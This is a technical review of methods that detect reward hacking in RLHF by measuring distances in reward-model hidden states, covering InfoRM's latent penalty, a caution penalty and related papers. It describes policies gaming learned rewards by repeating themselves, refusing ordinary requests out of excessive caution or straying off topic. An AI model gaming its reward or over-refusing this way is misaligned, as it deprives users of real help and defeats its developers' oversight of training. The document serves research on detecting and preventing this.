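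### Labels for hacked responses

GPT-4 labeled a response from the trained policy as hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. A typical hacked answer, about unusual Christmas traditions, ends with a long series of repeated good wishes.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), an earlier paper by the same lead author, checked such labels against human judgment. Two expert annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5 percent of 200 responses to general instructions from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 had trouble recognizing hacked summaries of Reddit posts, so the labels for those summaries came from InfoRM's latent space instead. The annotators agreed with 95 percent of those 200 labels, which is the most direct human evidence that outliers in this space are bad responses. But if only 5 percent of the summaries were hacked,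 labeling all of them normal would have matched the annotators equally often.

The labels cover only obvious failures. A fluent, relevant answer that earns a high reward for a false claim would be labeled normal, so the results don't show whether distance can detect subtler hacking.

### The three distances

Miao and colleagues plotted distances for three groups of Llama2-7B responses to AlpacaFarm prompts: the starting policy's responses, the trained policy's normal responses, and its hacked responses.

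| Distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Hacked responses form a separate cluster |
| Euclidean | The groups overlap heavily |
| Cosine | All groups peak sharply near zero |

The Mahalanobis result also held for the other three models and across 15 datasets. The comparison with the other two distances covers only one model and one dataset, and uses histograms without an AUROC or error rate.

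These histograms suggest that the latent space is still uneven, although the KL term pulls it toward equal variances. If the starting responses had the same variance c in every direction and no correlations, Mahalanobis distance would be Euclidean distance divided by √c, and the two histograms would have the same shape. They don't, so the variances must be unequal or the coordinates correlated. This is an inference, because Miao and colleagues don't report the eigenvalues. The difference in shape also implies that hacked responses differ from the starting ones mainly in directions where the starting ones vary little, like response C in the four-coordinate example.

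The noise offers one possible explanation. A coordinate's variance in s is the variance of its means plus the average variance of its noise. Suppose these add up to 1 in each of 128 coordinates, exactly as the KL term requires. In 8 informative coordinates the means have variance 0.9, and in the other 120 they have variance 0.001. If distances use only the means, the cloud is very uneven. Moving a response by two standard deviations in each of the 120 quiet coordinates then has very different effects:

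- Its squared Euclidean distance rises by 0.48, which is small compared with the usual standard deviation of 3.6.
- Its squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 480, which is 30 times the usual standard deviation of 16.

With the noise included, the same movement would add only 0.48 to both. The published formula for the latent vector includes the noise, but the pseudocode doesn't specify whether scoring does. Alternatively, the KL term may even out the preference data but not the starting policy's responses, which come from a different model.

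The cosine result suggests that the mean lies away from the origin. If the cloud were centered on the origin, cosine distances to the mean would be spread around 1. A typical distance of 0.05 would imply a mean cosine of about 0.90 between pairs of responses. This assumes that the plot shows distances to the mean of the starting responses. If it shows cosine similarities instead, a centered cloud would produce a peak near zero.

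Euclidean distance can still work in this kind of space if it isn't measured from the mean. *InfoRM* (2024), the conference paper that introduced the model, grouped the trained policy's responses into clusters. It then measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's center to the nearest starting response, weighted each distance by cluster size, and added them up. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, this sum jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared.

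A small example shows how both findings can be true. If the starting responses are at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), each is 10 from their mean. A new response at (0, 5) is only 5 from that mean, but its nearest-neighbor distance is 11.2. The three-way comparison therefore doesn't rule out Euclidean nearest-neighbor scores.

### A penalty on latent distance

Miao and colleagues turn the distance into a penalty during reinforcement learning:

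r̃ = r − γD

D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the starting responses, and γ has the same role as λ in the earlier formula. The best setting was γ = 0.1.

The penalty is fairly mild because it uses D rather than D². With 128 Gaussian coordinates, ordinary responses have a mean D of about 11.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. At γ = 0.1, differences in D between ordinary responses typically change the reward by less than 0.1, and a response at D = 30 loses only 1.9 more than an ordinary one.

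GPT-4 judged pairs of responses, seeing each pair in both orders. The table compares InfoRM with the latent penalty to InfoRM without a penalty and to InfoRM with the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy's token probabilities close to their starting values. Scores are the latent-penalty version's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| Model | No penalty, helpful prompts | No penalty, harmless prompts | KL penalty, helpful prompts | KL penalty, harmless prompts |
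|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +4.0 | +22.9 | +44.0 | +5.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +12.1 | +21.7 | +34.8 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 | +15.2 | +34.2 | +4.1 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.0 | +25.7 | +45.6 | +6.0 |

The latent penalty helps most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking. The KL penalty does nearly as well there, but it hurts performance much more on the helpfulness prompts. In a separate test with twice as many helpful as harmless prompts in training, which makes hacking rarer, the latent penalty beat no penalty by only 2.3 and 8.7 points.

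The training curves follow the same pattern. Policies trained on a standard reward model improved on the starting policy at first, then got much worse late in training. InfoRM prevented this decline on helpfulness prompts, but policies still got somewhat worse on harmlessness prompts. Adding the latent penalty made training more stable. The KL penalty also prevented the late decline but limited the improvement.

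GPT-4 supplied the win rates and the hacking labels, so any bias it has could affect both. *InfoRM* also included a test that doesn't depend on GPT-4, in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the preferences and the experimenters flipped 25 percent of the labels. The gold reward of policies trained on the bottleneck model still didn't collapse, whereas the standard model led to marked overoptimization.

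These results are good evidence that the penalty helps when the reward model is InfoRM. They don't show that the choice of distance matters for training, because Miao and colleagues report no runs with a Euclidean or cosine penalty. They also report no runs that apply a Mahalanobis penalty to a standard reward model's own embedding.

### The worst-case argument

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical justification for the penalty. Assume that the reward is linear in the latent vector and that the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the learned ones. The lowest reward consistent with that ellipsoid is then

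r − √B · √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. Measuring s from the mean of the starting responses gives the penalty they use.

Several of the proof's assumptions don't hold in the experiments. The proof assumes a linear decoder, but InfoRM's is a small neural network. It also treats the responses in the preference data as independent draws from the starting policy, but Anthropic's models wrote them, and two responses to the same prompt aren't independent. Differences between prompts cancel within a pair, so the preference data constrain some weights less than the proof assumes.

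The derivation also uses the worst weights for each response separately, instead of the worst weights for the policy's average reward. The two approaches give the same result only if the same weights are worst for every response. Otherwise, using separate weights is more pessimistic, as Zhang and colleagues prove when they compare their worst-case objective with penalties on individual responses.

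The argument doesn't require a bottleneck. It uses InfoRM only to justify assuming that the latent vectors have mean zero. Centering a standard reward model's embeddings makes their mean exactly zero, and a standard model's reward really is linear in its embedding, so the argument applies to a standard model at least as well.

### The outlier proportion

To monitor training, Miao and colleagues compute the Mahalanobis outlier proportion (MOP), the share of the policy's responses whose D² exceeds the 1 percent cutoff of the chi-squared distribution. When the policy trained on a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. With InfoRM and the latent penalty, it stayed low throughout, partly because the penalty directly discourages a large D.

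MOP also helped to choose settings, since it rose late in training when β or γ was below 0.1. Stopping training based on MOP gave policies trained on the standard reward model a higher win rate than policies trained with a KL penalty. This is encouraging because InfoRM was used only for monitoring in those runs, so training gave the policy no incentive to keep its latent distance low.

The 1 percent cutoff is harder to interpret partly because Miao and colleagues apply a "locality-preserving" map, which keeps nearby points close together, before computing D². They use it because it makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. They don't specify the map, but it can't be an invertible affine map, since that would leave D² unchanged. If it reduces the number of coordinates, the chi-squared test has to use the reduced number. If they fitted it to the starting responses and the new ones together,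 it could exaggerate the difference they are testing for, and the p-values would no longer be valid.

The other adjustment filters out starting responses with large Mahalanobis distances, so that the rest look approximately Gaussian. This makes the reference set fit the test better, but it doesn't change the new responses. For Gaussian data with 128 coordinates, discarding the farthest 5 percent lowers the estimated variances by only about 1.5 percent and raises the false-alarm rate only from 1 to about 1.4 percent.

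Heavy tails make the filter more harmful. In the earlier mixture of two variances, discarding the 42 percent of familiar embeddings beyond the cutoff and re-estimating the covariance raises the share of ordinary new responses beyond the cutoff to about 50 percent. The low MOP early in training suggests that false alarms were much less common in practice. Developers could avoid the problem by setting the cutoff from starting responses left out of the fit.

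### Outliers in a standard reward model

Miao and colleagues conclude that the link between outliers and hacking is unique to InfoRM's latent space, so their penalty and MOP apply only there. Their evidence is two plots made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbors together. In the plot for a standard reward model, the points are more dispersed and some outliers aren't hacked responses. *InfoRM* drew the same conclusion from similar plots.

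This is weak evidence for such a strong claim. t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between separate groups, so an isolated point on the plot may not be unusually far away in the original space. t-SNE also normally chooses neighbors by Euclidean distance, which a few high-variance directions can dominate. Neither paper reports Mahalanobis distances, MOP or an AUROC for the standard embedding, or reports trying a centered, whitened or length-normalized version of it. InfoRM's latent space would have failed a test based on Euclidean distance to the mean, so the standard embedding should at least get the same Mahalanobis test.

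Zhang and colleagues had already obtained a promising result without a bottleneck. They trained a standard reward model based on Llama-7B and scored each final-layer embedding h by

√(hᵀG⁻¹h), with G = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the embeddings in the preference data and λ is a small constant that makes G invertible. This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. If λ is negligible and there are n embeddings with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

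n × score² = D² + 1 − (c − 1)² / (1 + M²)

where c = μᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) and M² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The last term mostly cancels the effect of moving along the mean, so the score largely ignores changes that only make an embedding longer or shorter. For other movements it behaves like D².

A 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true rewards. The score rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards widened, on both Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. On the summaries, the score tracked this gap better than the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did.

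This result casts doubt on the claim that covariance-scaled distances work only with a bottleneck, but it doesn't refute the claim about individual outliers. The score and the reward gap both grew during training, so they could be correlated even if the score couldn't distinguish hacked from normal responses at the same training step.

### Less information or better geometry

Miao and colleagues attribute their result to the removal of irrelevant information. This is plausible because a standard embedding can contain many differences that don't affect the reward, and a Mahalanobis distance counts them all. InfoRM's training penalizes the information each coordinate carries, so the differences that remain are more likely to affect the reward.

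Some evidence suggests the bottleneck changes what the model learns. With Llama2-7B, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 64.9 to 68.7 percent, while accuracy on data like the training set barely changed. Policies trained on InfoRM also wrote shorter responses, which suggests InfoRM relies less on length as a sign of quality. But a reward model can improve without its outliers becoming more informative.

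The alternative explanation is that the latent space has better geometry. Its smaller number of coordinates could matter, because a shift in one direction is harder to detect among thousands of coordinates, and the covariance is easier to estimate in a smaller space. The pull toward a Gaussian may also reduce heavy tails. A mean closer to the origin or more equal variances would not be enough to explain the result, because Mahalanobis distance already corrects for both.

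An experiment could separate the explanations by computing Mahalanobis distances for the same labeled responses in several spaces. It would then compare the AUROC in each space for distinguishing the trained policy's hacked responses from its normal ones.

| Space | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Standard embedding, with and without length normalization | Whether correcting the geometry is enough |
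| Top 128 principal components of the standard embedding | Whether fewer coordinates are enough |
| A 128-coordinate layer trained without the KL term | Whether training a narrow layer is enough |
| The same layer, trained to have mean 0 and equal variances but without noise | Whether a more regular shape helps without a direct limit on information |
| InfoRM's latent space | The combined effect |

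The bottleneck would be unnecessary for detection if the standard embedding separated the groups as well as InfoRM. If only InfoRM separated them, the removal of information would better explain the separation.

The experiment would also need to control for which reward model the policy had trained on. If a policy learns to exploit a standard reward model, hacked responses may look normal in that model's embedding but unusual in any other network's, with or without a bottleneck. Scoring the responses with a second standard reward model, trained from a different random seed, would test for this. The first two rows of the table require only the hidden states of a reward model that Miao and colleagues have already trained.

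## Penalties that use uncorrected distances in reward models

A penalty computed from unscaled hidden states can reduce overoptimization. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block used one to raise accuracy on grade-school math problems from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. They describe no correction like that of Miao and colleagues, who scaled their distances by the covariance of the reference set. It is less clear why the penalty worked, because their examples suggest that it partly selected responses with the right format.

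### The caution penalty

Curiosity is a reinforcement-learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. Yu, Wu and Block use the reverse, caution, which subtracts the prediction error from the reward. Their target T is the hidden state after the first ten layers of a reward model built on DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. The penalty u is the squared error ‖P − T‖², where P is a separate network's prediction of T.

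The predictor learned from up to 5,000 responses by the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. These responses serve as the reference set, since the predictor should make small errors on similar text and larger errors elsewhere. Because they come from the policy and not from the reward model's preference data, u measures how unusual a response is for this policy on this kind of problem.

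For each test problem, the policy wrote up to 512 responses, and the experimenters picked one by its reward, its penalty or a weighted combination of the two. The table gives the accuracy of responses chosen from 512 samples. MATH-500 contains competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
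|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Adding the reward to the penalty raises accuracy by only 0.8 points on GSM8K and lowers it on the other two benchmarks, so most of the gain comes from choosing the most typical response. The gain is also smaller when the number of samples is well chosen, since the reward alone peaked at 79.3 percent on GSM8K and the combination at 82.6 percent.

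The paper's text gives the penalty's weight as 0.2, but its list of settings gives 0.8. In a test of different weights on GSM8K, accuracy with 512 samples was 72.5 percent at 0.2 and 81.0 percent at 0.8, so the main result almost certainly used 0.8. If so, the reward's weight is 0.2, a quarter of the penalty's.

### Which coordinates drive the prediction error

Written out by coordinate, the penalty is

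u = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − Tⱼ)²

A nonzero mean does little harm here, because the predictor can learn each coordinate's mean and the subtraction then removes it. Unequal variances do more harm. Suppose the hidden state has 768 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the others with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor leaves a tenth of each coordinate's variance unexplained. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the large coordinate contributes 54 percent of the average penalty but 99.9 percent of the penalty's variance between responses. The penalty affects the ranking only through these differences between responses.

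Yu, Wu and Block standardized the reward and the final penalty to mean 0 and variance 1, using a separate set of responses, but they don't describe rescaling the hidden states. Standardizing u makes its weight easier to interpret but doesn't change how u ranks the responses, so a dominant coordinate still determines that ranking.

Training may weaken the effect. The predictor is trained to minimize the same squared error, and fitting the large coordinate well reduces that error most. If the predictor explained 99.9 percent of that coordinate's variance, the coordinate's share of the variation in u would fall to about 10 percent on familiar responses. The share could rise again on unfamiliar responses, where the fit is worse. The paper doesn't report the coordinates' variances, so the size of the effect in this reward model is unknown. BERT has two outlier dimensions, so something similar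 is plausible in DeBERTa.

A better fit to the hidden states did not improve the penalty. Larger predictors reduced the prediction loss to 0.127, compared with 0.242 to 0.281 for simpler ones, but accuracy with 512 samples was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 percent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for the simpler ones. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the larger predictors also learned to reconstruct unfamiliar text. Alternatively, the loss may mostly reflect a few large coordinates and be a poor measure of how well the predictors fit the rest.

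They also tried a target network with random weights. At the best penalty weight, it gave 74.9 percent accuracy with 512 samples, against 81.0 percent with the reward model's features. No penalty weight with random targets improved on the reward model's peak accuracy. They conclude that the penalty needs features the reward model has learned. This is plausible, but a random network probably also spreads its variance differently across coordinates, so the comparison changes both the geometry and the content of the features. Standardizing both targets before training the predictors would separate the two effects.

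The paper's theory doesn't settle this either. It assumes that the true and learned rewards agree within a small subspace of the embedding space and may differ outside it. A predictor trained only inside the subspace then has an error roughly proportional to a response's distance from the subspace. Under these assumptions, the penalized choice beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log n). But the proof uses centered Gaussian embeddings and a target network with random weights, and the random-weight version did much worse in the experiment.

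### Format and length as explanations

The prompt told the policy to put its final answer after four hash signs. On a problem about laundry, a long, wrong response without this marker ranked first of 1,000 by reward but 996th after the penalty was applied. On a problem about a pet shop, a short, correct response with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block attribute part of the change to formatting. They add that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, and that the penalty alone at least filters out badly formatted ones.

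If the grader accepts an answer only after the marker, choosing well-formatted responses raises measured accuracy even if their reasoning is no better. The 1.7 percent score on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests that formatting affects the results, because many of its tasks are multiple-choice and random guessing should score far higher. The reward model may have been choosing responses from which the grader couldn't extract an answer. Regrading the chosen responses with a more lenient rule would show how much of the gain remains.

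Ignoring an instruction is still a fault, so a penalty that detects it is useful, though less so against subtler hacking.

Response length could matter too. The paper doesn't specify whether the squared error is a sum over tokens, an average, or the error at a single token. A sum would penalize long responses simply for having more tokens, and the reward model in this experiment favored long ones.

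### Distance and disagreement in *Pessimism's Paradox*

Sahoo and colleagues found that policies could show more reward hacking even though their responses lay slightly closer to the reference mean. They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its setting β controls how strongly the policy stays near its starting point. They then optimized each of three policies against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured true performance on GSM8K.

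| β | Cosine distance to the reference mean | Standard deviation across reward models | Hacking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The reference mean comes from a sample of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The sample size is the square root of the number of training examples, which would be a little over 200 if the training set was 80 percent of the dataset's roughly 60,000 pairs. Each embedding is an average over all tokens in one reward model's next-to-last layer.

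An off-center mean can't create this trend alone, because all the responses went through the same reward model and share the same offset, but it can make the trend look smaller than it is. As the cosine distance falls from 0.175 to 0.163, the squared length of the part of an embedding perpendicular to the mean falls from 0.47 to 0.43 times that of the part along it, a 9 percent drop in the ratio.

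Sahoo and colleagues propose that less varied responses could produce such a drop, but a small change in length could also produce it. If the perpendicular part came from independent variation between tokens, averaging over 10 percent more tokens would be enough. A 5 percent increase in the part along the mean would also be enough. A massive activation at the first token could cause that increase in shorter responses, because the first token counts for more of their average.

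The paper gives little evidence of reduced diversity. Its abstract mentions lower cosine distances between pairs of responses, but the paper reports none of the values. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.81 to 0.82 in all three settings and rose slightly during optimization in the most conservative one. In the appendix's proof, entropy increases with β, which is the opposite of the claim the proof is meant to support.

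The rise in disagreement is also hard to interpret, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant b in a reward. Three reward models can therefore differ by meaningless constants, and these differences affect the standard deviation of their raw scores. Subtracting each model's average reward on a common set of responses would remove them. The distances and the disagreement also seem to come from different responses, since the published procedure measures distance before optimization and disagreement during it. Even well-measured disagreement may be a weak signal of reward error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work in which the two were only weakly related, partly because all the ensemble members started from the same language model.

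The hacking measure could make the lowest β look safest because of one unlucky first measurement. It divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the amounts by which the first ratio exceeds the second, so negative differences add nothing. For the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The divisor would then be only the tiny constant that prevents division by zero (about 0.00000012), and a later accuracy of 36 percent would produce a difference of that size.

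Even without these problems, two unrelated quantities would have a 1 in 6 chance of rising together perfectly across only three settings.

### Hidden-state similarity in R2M

The clearest separation between hacked and normal responses in uncorrected hidden states comes from a policy, not a reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, took 100 prompts from UltraFeedback and hand-labeled eight hacked and eight normal responses to each. They ran every prompt and response through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last-layer states over all tokens, and computed raw cosine similarities.

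| Pair of responses | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both hacked | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One hacked, one normal | 0.45 |

A shared offset can't explain this gap, because it would push all three averages toward 1. The cosines also imply a distance score. After length normalization, the average squared distance to the mean of the normal responses is

- 1 − 2(0.75) + 0.75 = 0.25 for another normal response
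- 1 − 2(0.45) + 0.75 = 0.85 for a hacked response

Hacked responses are more than three times as far by this measure. If the published averages include each response's similarity to itself, which is always 1, the first two cosines fall to about 0.62 and 0.71 when it is excluded, and the separation is still large.

However, the embeddings also average over the prompt's tokens. All 16 responses share a prompt, which makes their embeddings more alike, but the prompt has less weight when the response is long. If hacked responses were much longer or shorter than normal ones, the difference in length alone would reduce the similarity between the groups. Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal lengths, or one without the largest coordinates. They also use normal responses to the same prompt as reference points, which a developer scoring a new prompt wouldn't have.

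The paper also tests similarity among 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback. Responses with the same label were more similar on average, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Because Huang and colleagues rescaled the cosine similarities to run from 0 to 1, the plot doesn't show how large the gap was before rescaling.

They also fed the same text to the policy at four points in training, from step 60 to step 240, and found clearly different hidden states. A reference set of policy states would therefore go out of date during training, and familiar text could start to look unfamiliar. A frozen reward model avoids this problem. Their method, R2M, gives the policy's hidden states to the reward model as extra input and doesn't compute a distance penalty, so its higher win rates are not evidence that such a penalty works.

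### Centroids as rewards and verifiers

Other researchers use distance to a group's mean, or centroid, to judge whether a solution is correct. These methods also use the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, so they are related to a reward-model penalty but don't test it directly.

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a model's hidden states at the start of its reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to get a centroid for each group. It classifies a new solution as correct if the solution's differences are closer to the correct centroid in Euclidean distance, averaged over layers. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, this method classified 80.9 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, compared with 58.6 percent when GPT-4o classified them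 from their text.

Having two centroids reduces the damage from rogue dimensions. For squared distances within one layer,

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² − 2x·(a − b)

so a coordinate in which the centroids a and b agree drops out, however much it varies. A penalty with a single reference mean has no such protection. Neither does averaging over layers, where layers with larger hidden states count for more.

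Liang and colleagues also ranked solutions only by their distance to the centroid of correct solutions. A majority vote among the 16 closest of 64 solutions was right on 70.0 percent of the problems, compared with 56.7 percent for a vote among all 64. Raw distance to one centroid can thus be useful when the reference set contains only responses known to be correct. The classifier helped less on a stronger 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy was 81.1 percent, but the published error rates imply that accepting every solution would have been about 78 percent accurate.

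In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used no labels. They divided each final hidden state by its length, estimated a centroid from a group of responses to the same prompt, and rewarded responses for being close to it. Among solutions sampled for GSM8K, the average distance from the centroid was 0.249 for 913 correct solutions and 1.029 for 34 incorrect ones.

Correct solutions outnumbered incorrect ones by 27 to 1 in that sample, so the centroid was bound to lie among them. The distance measures agreement with the majority, which is a good sign of correctness only when the majority is right. An unfinished solution might also be an outlier because it ends on a different kind of token.

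Their experiments do suggest that the choice of embedding matters. In all three models they tested, training with the last token's state raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.5 to 2.9 points compared with training with an average over tokens. Sahoo et al. and Huang et al. both used averages, so their results may not hold for the last-token embedding that a reward model usually scores.

### Reward errors between nearby responses

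Raw distances also affect how a reward model learns. Let h₊ and h₋ be the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, and p the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The gradient for the reward weights w has length

(1 − p) ‖h₊ − h₋‖

If the model is equally unsure about two pairs, but the embeddings in one pair are ten times as far apart, that pair changes w ten times as much. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that this distance is also closely related to the size of the updates to the rest of the network. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels a shared offset but not a rogue dimension that varies between responses, so that dimension can determine which pairs influence training most.

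The paper contrasts a safety example, where the two responses differ in content and style, with a pair of similar responses, one correct and one incorrect. The similar pair produces a smaller distance and a weaker update, though telling its responses apart may be just as important. A reward model could therefore be least reliable when comparing responses that are close together. A distance penalty would give both responses nearly the same u, so it would not correct the reward model's mistake in comparing them.

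### Checks for telling geometry from unreliability

A few measurements could show whether a distance penalty detects unreliable rewards or mainly reflects the geometry of the embeddings. They require the hidden states, the response lengths and, for the last one, some measure of true quality.

The mean cosine of random pairs in the reference set shows how much a shared direction compresses cosine distances. For Euclidean distances, the largest coordinate's share of the variance is more informative. With a penalty like caution, where the coordinates of the prediction error matter, developers can calculate each coordinate's share of the variation in u directly:

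shareⱼ = Cov((Pⱼ − Tⱼ)², u) / Var(u)

The shares add up to 1. If one coordinate has a share of 0.9, the penalty mostly measures that coordinate. This isn't necessarily wrong, but developers should then find out what the coordinate responds to.

If the score is a distance to the k-th neighbor, developers should also check for hubs using the skewness of the k-occurrences.

Next, they can correlate u with the response's length and with the norm of its embedding. These correlations should be computed within prompts, because best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. If u correlates strongly with length, they should compare responses of similar length. In Saghir's tests, this control removed nearly all of one score's apparent ability to detect spam.

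The most direct check is to plot reward error against distance, before and after rescaling the embeddings. For GSM8K, the true reward is whether the answer is correct. Other tasks need human ratings or a gold reward model.

| Error rises with raw distance | Error rises with rescaled distance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The signal doesn't depend on a few dominant coordinates |
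| No | Yes | Dominant coordinates were hiding a useful signal |
| Yes | No | The signal is in the dominant coordinates, or rescaling amplified noise |
| No | No | This distance doesn't identify unreliable rewards |

The plot can mislead if it doesn't account for the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, both Gaussian with mean 0 and the same variance. Then half of any high learned reward is error on average, and every score that rises with the learned reward will seem to predict error. Comparing responses with nearly equal learned rewards avoids this. If the more distant responses are worse in that comparison, subtracting a distance penalty should improve the choice of response.

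Removing the largest coordinates and, separately, the same number of random ones as a control would help to interpret the third row of the table. If the relationship disappears only when the largest coordinates are removed, the next step is to match the responses for length and format. If the relationship remains after matching, that is better evidence that the largest coordinates carry information about the reward's reliability. Yu, Wu and Block could run these checks on caution using the GSM8K responses they have already generated, retraining only the predictor on standardized hidden states.
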